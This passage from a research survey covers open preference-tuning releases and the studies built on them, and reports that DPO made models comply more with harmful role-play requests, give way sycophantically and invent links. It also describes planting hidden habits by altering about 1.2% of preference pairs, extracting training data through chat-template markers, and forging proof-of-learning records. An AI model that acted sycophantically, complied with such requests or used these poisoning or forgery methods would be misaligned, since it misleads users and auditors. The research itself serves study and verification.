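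Tülu 3 set the pattern in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its data, training code and evaluation tools, along with the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so an outsider can rerun any of the three stages from the checkpoint before it. But the model starts from Llama 3.1, and Meta hasn't published that model's pretraining data, so outsiders can measure a behavior in the base model but can't trace it to the data. The preference pairs also don't identify the models that wrote the answers.

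Olmo 3 closes both gaps because Ai2 trained the base model itself and recorded which models wrote the answers. In a post about how outsiders used the release, Ai2 (2026) says it includes the individual preferred and rejected answers, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and the OLMES standard set of tests. OLMo 2, the previous generation, also came with training logs.

Even Olmo 3 depends on closed models, chiefly GPT-4.1, which picked the preferred response in nearly half of the preference pairs. No people labelled any of the pairs, so outsiders can't use the release to study how the choice of annotators shapes a model, the question Casper and colleagues raised about ChatGPT.

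NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 is a partly open release. When NVIDIA announced the family in December 2025, it promised to publish the weights, the training software, the recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Because some data may not be redistributable, outsiders may get only part of a training mixture. To repeat the last stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, they would also need the first distilled model and the teacher models.

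The abstract of *K2-Horizon* (2026) mentions pretraining data but no post-training data. The abstract may not list everything released, so anyone who hopes to rerun the model's preference tuning should first check whether the release includes the preference pairs, because open pretraining data can't replace them.

### What a rerun costs

DPO on a small model is cheap. For *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its SFT checkpoint on about 209,000 preference pairs, 80% of the official set. One run took about 40 GPU-hours, or about $80 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. They kept only English, single-turn pairs of at most 2,048 tokens, so a run on the full set would cost somewhat more.

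Reinforcement learning at full scale is far more expensive. By Lambert's estimate, the run for Olmo 3.1 took about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000 at the same price. That model is larger, with 32 billion parameters, but if the compute for DPO grows in proportion to model size, DPO on it would take about 180 GPU-hours, still some 800 times less. Much of the difference comes from generating new, often very long answers during reinforcement learning.

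Outsiders can afford to train and compare many models at $80 a run. Dutulescu and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ and found that standard DPO did best near 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. Blank and colleagues trained more than 30 models for their study of sycophancy. At 40 GPU-hours each, 30 models would take 1,200 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what the Olmo 3.1 run took. The low price may be one reason outside work on these releases has concentrated on DPO.

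### Whether reruns match the original

Most of these studies change the recipe on purpose, so they don't show whether a faithful rerun would reproduce Ai2's model. Dutulescu and colleagues also ran standard DPO for comparison, and it raised the average over 11 tests from 39.86 to 41.02. This wasn't a rerun of Ai2's recipe, because they used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1, while Ai2 used $10^{-6}$ and 5, which Blank and colleagues kept. It does show that most of the data still helps a little under quite different settings.

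Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, came closer. They describe their DPO versions of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 as local reproductions of Ai2's checkpoints. They needed these mainly as baselines for testing changes to training, which only requires the baseline and the changed run to share one setup.

There is better evidence that reproductions share one of the recipe's side effects, greater compliance with harmful requests. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri found that DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's compliance with harmful requests framed as role-play from 39.3% to 70.0%. Bhalla and colleagues also saw compliance rise in their reproductions. The two teams used different tests, so their results agree only on the direction of the change, not its size. They also weren't independent, since Aranguri belonged to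 both.

A cleaner test would use the noise floor described earlier, which requires a second official DPO checkpoint trained with a different seed. Training that checkpoint for a 7-billion-parameter model would cost Ai2 roughly $100.

Researchers often test tools that look for hidden behaviour on models with planted habits. The pre-DPO checkpoint also lets outsiders plant a habit during ordinary preference tuning, where an accidental one would arise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from that checkpoint after altering roughly 1.2% of its preference data so that the preferred answers brought up Italian food. For comparison, it added the same habit to the finished DPO model with a separate round of training.

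### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to predict, before any training, what a model would learn from a preference dataset. For their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's SFT data. They then examined the 259,922 pairs in Dolci Instruct DPO, Olmo 3's preference set, in four steps.

1. They passed each prompt and both answers through the fine-tuned model. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity, broke that activity down into features, each of which responds to a certain kind of content, such as refusals or religious texts.
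2. They grouped features that tend to be active together.
3. They sorted the pairs into 512 topics according to the features found in either answer, ignoring which answer had won. If they had sorted by the winner, the next step would have been circular.
4. Within each topic, they measured whether a group of features appeared more in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.

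For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, each feature counts +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the group is $u_{i,m}$. The prediction for topic $B_k$ is then

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose the refusal features average −0.30 among pairs about dangerous requests and −0.05 among all other pairs. The difference is −0.25, so DPO should make refusals of dangerous requests rarer. Subtracting the average for the other pairs corrects for general tendencies, such as differences in length. If preferred answers are usually longer, they will contain more of nearly every feature. The researchers also split the dataset in half and kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves.

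They then ran DPO and compared the predictions with how the model's answers had changed. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between feature groups ($R^2=0.9$). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. The researchers expected it to do worse because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts for this comparison came from Dolci, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the method would predict behaviour on very different prompts.

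One prediction concerned safety. Dolci contains pairs in which the preferred answer complies with a dangerous request and the rejected answer refuses. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the research, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer, and the preferred answer plays along. After DPO, a model that had refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller tried to help.

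Bhalla and colleagues checked this on three models trained on Dolci (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B) and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on Tülu 3's 337,000 pairs. On standard safety tests, the models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless ones, including requests that only sound dangerous. DPO had therefore made the models less likely to refuse in general, which was an improvement only for the harmless requests.

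### Repairing the data or the training

The researchers tried several ways to keep the improvement and undo the harm. The simplest was to filter out the pairs that taught compliance. Another, reward shaping, leaves the pairs alone but changes the reward that DPO learns from:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ scores how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the preferred answer complies and scores 2, the rejected answer refuses and scores 0, and the pair would normally teach a reward gap of 1 in favour of complying. With $\lambda=0.5$ the gap falls to 0, and the pair no longer teaches compliance. With $\lambda=1$ it becomes −1, and the pair teaches refusal.

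Filtering can at best stop a pair from training the model to comply, while reward shaping can reverse the pair's effect. In the experiments, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain on general tests. The researchers dropped a method that added instructions to the training prompts because its results were so inconsistent. The best repair in the paper changed the training objective, not the data, although Goodfire's summary describes training on a "debugged dataset".

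Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, offers stronger evidence for correcting the data. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which had also learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse. To find the pairs responsible, they used a probe, a simple detector of a pattern in the model's internal activity. They report that removing the flagged pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63% without hurting general performance. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same pairs cut it by 78%, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong.

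Bhalla and colleagues had less success with narrower habits. Their method turned up four that DPO had strengthened in the Dolci-trained Llama:

- flattering people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics;
- writing questionable fan fiction, including a very specific genre in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish;
- recognizing which benchmark a test question came from;
- adding links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented.

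The repairs reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs didn't fully work. The researchers found a likely reason in the SFT data, where the same kind of story was much more common, and an outsider with only the preference pairs would have missed it.

The researchers' formula treats each behaviour as separate, but many are linked. When they tried to reduce only bold text, most methods also changed the number of tables, emojis and dashes. To confirm that the approach could fix a known problem, they altered about 5% of the SFT and preference data so that answers mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on the general tests, and the repairs sharply reduced this.

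Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for people who train models, and Ai2's post promotes Ai2's own releases, so both have an interest in reporting favorable results. But anyone can download Dolci and look at the preference pairs.

The study required the individual preferred and rejected answers. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a co-author, told Ai2 that having these answers let the team predict regressions and trace those regressions to individual data points. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after DPO could have shown that refusals fell, but not which pairs caused the fall.

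### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, a side effect that nobody could find by reading the preference pairs. They asked models multiple-choice questions and challenged correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic. They used 1,000 questions and 11 challenges, for a total of 11,000 conversations per model.

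Olmo 3 7B gave in during 12.5% of these conversations after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in its final version, after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the increase came during DPO.

To find the cause, Blank and colleagues went back to the SFT checkpoint and trained it separately on the two main parts of the preference data. With only the GPT-judged pairs, the rate was 21.1%, so these pairs alone produced a little under half of the original increase. With only the delta learning pairs, in which the Qwen3-32B response is always preferred to the Qwen3-0.6B response, the rate was 38.1%, higher than with the full dataset. The paper's main text gives 35% for this second model, but its detailed table gives 38.1%.

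Their explanation starts from the mathematics of DPO. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected model would write answer $y$. Training then favours whatever the first model does more often than the second, including things that never come up in the data. Qwen3-32B gave way to challenges 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. To test the idea, Blank and colleagues wrote new answers to the delta learning prompts with other models and trained 15 more versions of Olmo 3. These are six of the combinations, with each model's own rate in brackets and $s_C$ and $s_R$ standing for those rates.

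| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

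Across all the combinations, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The contrast between the two answer models mattered more than how often the preferred one gave way. In the first row, the trained model gave way nearly three times as often as Qwen3-32B itself, much as Geng and colleagues' model used far more headings than its training data did. Llama 3.1 8B gives way much more often than Qwen3-32B, but training a model to prefer its answers to those of another Llama with a fairly high rate hardly raised the trained model's rate.

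The fourth row is an exception. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its answers nearly doubled the rate from 12.5%. Something else about the larger model's answers must have contributed, so a developer who matched the two models' rates would probably reduce the problem but not rule it out.

The pairs themselves look harmless. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. A judge model classified about 6% of both preferred and rejected answers as agreeing with an opinion or belief the user expressed. When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so the labels seem to discourage sycophancy.

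Filtering the data did not reduce the rate either, even when Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs. They also trained on random samples of the delta learning pairs. With 10,000 pairs the rate rose only to 14.3%, with 50,000 it reached 27.3%, and with 75,000 it nearly matched that of the official DPO checkpoint. The effect seems to come from small contributions from pairs across the whole dataset, unlike harmful compliance, which Xiao and Aranguri could trace to a limited set of pairs.

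A test on Tülu 3 supports the explanation. The official preference data lowered the model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the answers with those of the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

One limit of these results is that every trained model had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test also leans towards easy questions, because a question qualified only if all 49 models in the study answered it correctly, and only 7.3% of the original questions qualified. The margins of error, under one percentage point for most models, don't account for differences between training runs, but the 17-point gap between the two parts of the dataset is far larger than the usual variation between DPO runs.

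The first finding required the SFT checkpoint, without which nobody could have known that the rate was 12.5% before DPO. To explain the increase, Blank and colleagues also needed to know which models had written the answers. An outsider who lacked that record could have read all 259,922 pairs and still not found the cause.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where they conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from pretraining and SFT. They tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (a fully open 3-billion-parameter model) at every stage, using three other measures of sycophancy. In all nine combinations of model and measure, the SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92% of the model's score after preference tuning.

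Putting both studies' figures for Olmo 3 7B together makes the disagreement smaller.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: a challenge that names no other answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank and colleagues: a challenge that names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Yang and colleagues: repeated rebuttals of a correct answer | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
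| Yang and colleagues: agreeing with the user's opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Yang and colleagues: protecting the user's self-image | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Olmo 3 was already very sycophantic after SFT on every test except the first, so DPO had less room to make it worse. DPO seems to have taught it to give way even when the user offered no alternative. In Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four. Three of those four were the Olmo 3 rows in this table, while Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 mostly stayed level or improved. This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's preference data has an effect that Tülu 3's doesn't.

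Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that DPO on Dolci barely changed general sycophancy scores, which were already high. So a developer who wanted a less sycophantic model would probably have to change the SFT data as well as the preference pairs. The largest increase in Yang and colleagues' scores for Olmo 3, nearly 12 points on opinions, came after DPO, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues could see these changes only because the models' developers had published a checkpoint for every stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* similarly uses Olmo's checkpoints to track how the model's values change over post-training.

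### Small open models and frontier models

These findings may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger and trained differently. Size is a weak reason to doubt the safety finding, since Bhalla and colleagues saw refusals of harmful requests fall in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and with two different preference datasets. It is a stronger reason to doubt the sycophancy finding, since Blank and colleagues trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Size can also change which training method works best, as it did for SimPO.

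The difference in training methods matters more. Blank and colleagues got similar or higher rates with six alternatives to DPO, but all six train on answers marked as good or bad. Training only on the preferred answers gave a smaller increase, to 21.3%. Most leading 2026 recipes now use reinforcement learning, often followed by distillation from several teachers. Distillation has no rejected answers to push the student away from, so the student is less likely to go further than its teacher. The effect might be weaker with distillation, or appear earlier, while the teachers are being trained, but nobody can tell from experiments on Olmo 3.

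Facts about Dolci's pairs don't carry over to a developer who never used them, but the way such problems arise may. A frontier developer might well use its best model for preferred answers and an older one for rejected answers, and the differences between the two models could affect the result even if every pair looks fine. Outsiders can learn what to test for from the open models, though they can't use them to prove that this happens elsewhere.

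A frontier developer could do this test with little effort. It already has the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning, and it could run Blank and colleagues' 11,000 short conversations on each without training anything. Outsiders can't do this for closed models or most open-weight ones, so for now only the developers can find out whether the objection is right.

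## Checking a model whose recipe is not public

For most open-weight models, outsiders lack the data and checkpoints that made the studies of Olmo 3 possible. They can try to infer the training recipe from the weights, or the developer can let someone check its training records confidentially.

### Getting training data back out of a model

A chat model can recite some of the examples from its own post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* by giving a model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat template. Such markers usually appear only in post-training data. The model responds by generating a user's question and then answering it. The questions often resemble those in the training data.

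Barbero and colleagues did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 SFT examples are public, and looked for the training example closest to each generated text. They measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and counted a similarity of 0.95 or more as a match.

Character-by-character comparison missed most of these matches. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the right answer and the original working, but changed the incorrect answer choices. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the character similarity was 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching undercounts the matches at least tenfold. That estimate depends on their threshold for a match, which they chose by reading examples, and on counting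 a question with altered details as a match.

They then filtered the extracted examples with Google's Gemini 2.5, fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them, and compared the resulting model with their own rerun of the fine-tuning on the original data.

| Test | Original SFT data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
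| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Average | 50.9 | 49.7 |

The average score fell by only 1.2 points, although the extracted examples contained about a third fewer tokens. The instruction-following score fell by 16 points, probably because the model generated few instruction-following examples. These scores are weaker evidence of recovered data than they seem, because a finished chat model wrote the extracted answers. Training on them is therefore also a form of distillation, which could work quite well even if none of the questions came from the original data.

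The method also recovered data from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model tuned with PPO, recited some of its training questions word for word, and the probability of some questions had risen from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during training. This is odd, because PPO rewards the answers and not the questions. SFT usually ignores the questions too. Barbero and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for SFT. If a training step raises the probability of answer $A$ to question $Q$, the probability of the question changes by roughly

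$$\Delta \log P(Q)\;\approx\;\eta\;\nabla\log P(A\mid Q)\cdot\nabla\log P(Q)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the answer also makes the question more likely. They present this as speculation.

They did not try to extract the 378,000 preference pairs that OLMo 2 was also trained on. The same method might recover the prompts, but rejected answers should be hard to recover because DPO makes them less likely relative to the preferred ones. Generated answers also carry no label, so an outsider couldn't tell whether an answer had been preferred or rejected.

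Checking a match requires the real training data, so the researchers worked with fully open releases. They also got plausible questions from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, including one about a Python error, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether these came from its training data. The match rate for OLMo 2 is a poor guide to Qwen, because models reproduce some examples much more often than others. Examples that exist in several versions, or that resemble pretraining text, seem to be the easiest to extract.

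### Searching for data that would explain the weights

Another method compares the weights before and after fine-tuning. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for examples that would have moved the weights in the observed direction. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_f$ the weights afterwards, and $g(x)$ the change that a training step on text $x$ would make to $\theta_0$. Each text gets the score

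$$s(x)=g(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). A text whose step is (2, 0) scores 3×2 + 1×0 = 6, and one whose step is (−1, 1) scores −2, so the first is the better candidate. Picking only the top scorers gives many near-duplicates, so the method adds texts one at a time and tracks their combined direction.

Morris and colleagues first tested this on a version of GPT-2 that sorts news into four topics. They chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the finished classifier and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier sorted 80% of news items correctly, compared with 66% when trained on random passages and 88% when trained on the real data. They then tried Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on web documents, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 2.30 with the selected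 texts, 3.31 with random texts and 2.01 with the real data.

The texts selected for Llama were a working substitute for the training data, but they were hardly more similar to it than random texts were (a distance of 1.329 against 1.331). They could help someone build a similar model, but they don't reveal what the developer used.

The method also requires the checkpoint from just before the fine-tuning, the type of optimizer and the number of training steps. Morris and colleagues tested it on classification and SFT, not preference tuning. A version for DPO seems possible. Swapping the labels on a pair reverses its first training step, so the weight change should contain some information about the labels.

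### The reward hidden in two checkpoints

The checkpoints from just before and just after DPO reveal more about preferences. With both, anyone can calculate the reward that DPO learned (the implicit reward), apart from the amount that depends only on the prompt:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,h_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, which equals the answer's log-probability after DPO minus its log-probability before.

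Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form, so the formula does not limit which preferences DPO can learn.

An outsider can score any answers this way, including ones they wrote themselves. Take two answers to a borderline request, with invented log-probabilities.

| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
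|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Long, helpful answer | −66 | −60 | +6 |

DPO raised the helpful answer's log-probability by 4 relative to the refusal's. An outsider with only the final checkpoint would see log-probabilities of −40 for the refusal and −60 for the helpful answer, and might conclude that DPO had favoured the refusal. The refusal was already more probable before DPO because it is a short, ordinary sentence and the helpful answer is long. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward gap is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the helpful answer is preferred. Without $\beta$, the outsider couldn't calculate the reward gap or this probability.

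The missing amount matters when the prompts differ, so a change of +6 on one prompt and +2 on another doesn't mean the first answer earned a higher reward.

*RewardBench* (2024) measured how much the earlier checkpoint helps. It used DPO models as reward models and counted how often they scored the better of two answers higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | With the reference model | Without it |
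|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 |

The largest losses were mostly on safety, where Tülu 2 13B dropped 36.5 points. Using a similar but incorrect reference model lowered results to about chance. In *RM-Bench* (2024), DPO models trained on four different preference datasets scored between 44.6% and 54.4% without their reference model.

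The developer has to identify the reference model as well as publish it. *RewardBench* notes that the releases of Mixtral and the Qwen chat models gave little more detail than "trained with DPO". On ordinary chat questions, three Qwen models scored 25 to 36 points higher without a reference model, possibly because the checkpoint used as the reference in the test wasn't the one Qwen's developers had started from.

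*From r to Q\** (2024) expresses the implicit reward as a sum of log-ratios, one for each token, so an outsider can see which tokens contributed most. If nearly all of a +6 reward came from a bold heading, DPO may have taught the model formatting more than helpfulness.

Few models allow this check. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses ten with public checkpoints from before and after DPO. Nine come from Ai2 and the other is Zephyr, so outsiders can already download the preference data for all of them. The check would be more useful on a model whose developer keeps its preference pairs private but is willing to publish one extra checkpoint. Publishing it would also help rivals, since *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes several projects that used such checkpoints to label new preference data.

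For a model tuned with reinforcement learning, the formula gives the reward only if training reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Real runs stop earlier, and some recipes have no drift penalty. The log-ratio still shows which answers became more likely, but it can differ from the reward the developer used.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

A developer's statement about its base model is easier to check. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. The test makes altered copies of the weights that training was equally likely to produce, for example by renumbering interchangeable parts of the network. If the models were independent, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the real pair would be more similar than every pair made with 999 such copies. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked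 model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Some tests work without the suspect model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives random prompts to the suspect model and its possible source, then checks whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated control models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the original model saw its training texts, which leaves traces in models derived from it. This test requires at least part of the original training record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, and either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

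Such tests show that two models are related, but they don't identify the preference pairs used in tuning. A model trained on answers from another company's model can have unrelated weights, so comparing weights would not settle the dispute over distillation.

### Showing the records to an auditor

The simplest form of confidential disclosure is to let an auditor read the preference pairs, annotator instructions and training logs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, suggests that the trust could do such checks itself or hire verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy.

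An auditor can investigate matters that leave no trace in the weights. For example, they could check vendor invoices, compare timestamps and interview annotators to find out whether people marked the preference pairs. The work mainly takes staff time and needs no new technology, so it would suit preference tuning at any scale. But everyone else has to trust the auditor, who has to trust that the developer trained on the files it showed them.

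### Fixing the data before training

A developer can make the files harder to alter without detection by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one before training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. If the developer later shows a file to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the file has not changed.

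This kind of commitment takes very little computation, even for millions of pairs. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree, it can reveal some pairs and prove that they belong to the file without revealing the others. If 1% of the pairs broke a stated rule, an auditor who drew 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

The hash proves that the file existed at a certain time, but not that the developer trained on it or that the developer used nothing else.

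### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to connect the data to the finished model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records which data it used between them. A verifier reruns a random selection of the training segments between checkpoints and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Because reruns rarely match exactly, the verifier has to accept small differences.

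If five of 100 segments are false and the verifier reruns ten at random, there is a 58% chance that it misses all five. The tolerance also gives a developer room to cheat. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) produced false records with much less computation than honest training requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different verification settings. It concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimizes.

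A third weakness matters more for documentation because it could let a record pass verification while listing the wrong training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how someone can replace data points in the record with others that produce almost the same updates.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to make that substitution harder. They calculate the random seed from hashes of all the training examples:

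$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, $\circ$ joins the hashes and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines the order of the data, so changing one example changes the order of all of them. A developer therefore can't secretly replace an example and keep the rest of the record.

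The verifier then has to check that training really followed this order. Choi and colleagues found that a model remembers an example best just after training on it. They measure this as

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen text}-\text{loss on }d$$

where $W$ is a checkpoint. If the loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.8 on the example, the result is 0.2. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the example's place in the record. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the example or invented the checkpoint.

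With 1% of the data, these tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Rerunning suspicious segments takes more. Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. It detected false records that joined two separate runs and records that listed data not used in training. The memory test couldn't find undisclosed additions, because the verifier didn't know what to test for. But adding 5% of computer code to one segment caused a visible jump in the weights, and a rerun of that segment confirmed it.

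Modest additions to a few segments can still go undetected. This is a serious gap for preference tuning, because altering about 1.2% of the preference pairs was enough to create the Italian-food habit.

DPO trains on a fixed file, so the scheme might be adapted to it. The memory test would have to change, though, because the probability of the preferred answer often falls during DPO. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the policy generates its answers during training, so nobody can hash them beforehand. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

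The verifier also sees the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, which would reduce the risk of a leak.

Newer systems try to make such checks practical. *Training Witnesses* (2026) covers GPT-style models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and reports detecting attacks on the data with practical overheads. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records and selective reruns to audit fine-tuning bought from a supplier.

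### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights, while keeping both secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that does this and then answers an auditor's questions about the data, with a proof for each answer.

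Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computing. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image network. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning on billion-parameter language models, and reduces the computing needed by covering only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others unchanged. Its developers report 122 to 249 seconds per step, according to *ReplayAudit*. At that speed, a run as long as Huang and colleagues' DPO training, about 1,450 steps, would take two to four days to prove. Proving DPO itself would probably take longer, because each step involves two answers per prompt and a reference model.

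*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists DPO as a possible extension of its method and explains which calculations the proof would then have to cover. The method would also let a developer reveal a summary figure, such as the share of medical examples, without showing the examples.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving only a test result, not the training. The auditor chooses a measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. For the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

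Outsiders don't need a proof of an open-weight model's test score, since they can run the test themselves. A proof could be useful for the private checkpoint from just before preference tuning, because the developer could prove the scores before and after tuning while keeping the earlier weights secret. But the proof wouldn't show that tuning started from that checkpoint, so a developer could exaggerate the gain by committing to a worse one.

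### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the code they loaded, using a key installed by the manufacturer. If the program also records hashes of its input data and final weights, the signed record links the code, data and weights. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer and can inspect the code can check the record without seeing the data.

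Attestation doesn't depend on repeating the calculation, so rounding differences don't matter. It could also cover reinforcement learning, because the program can record each answer as the policy writes it. A hosted judge would still run outside the protected area, so the record could show which scores came back but not which model produced them. The developer needs suitable hardware for the whole run, and a flaw in the processor's security would undermine every record the processor had signed.

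The methods also differ in whom they convince.

| Method | Who sees the private files | Whom everyone else must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor access | The auditor | The auditor |
| Hash published before training | Nobody, until the developer reveals them | Nobody, for the date and contents alone |
| Proof-of-learning or proof-of-training-data | The verifier | The verifier |
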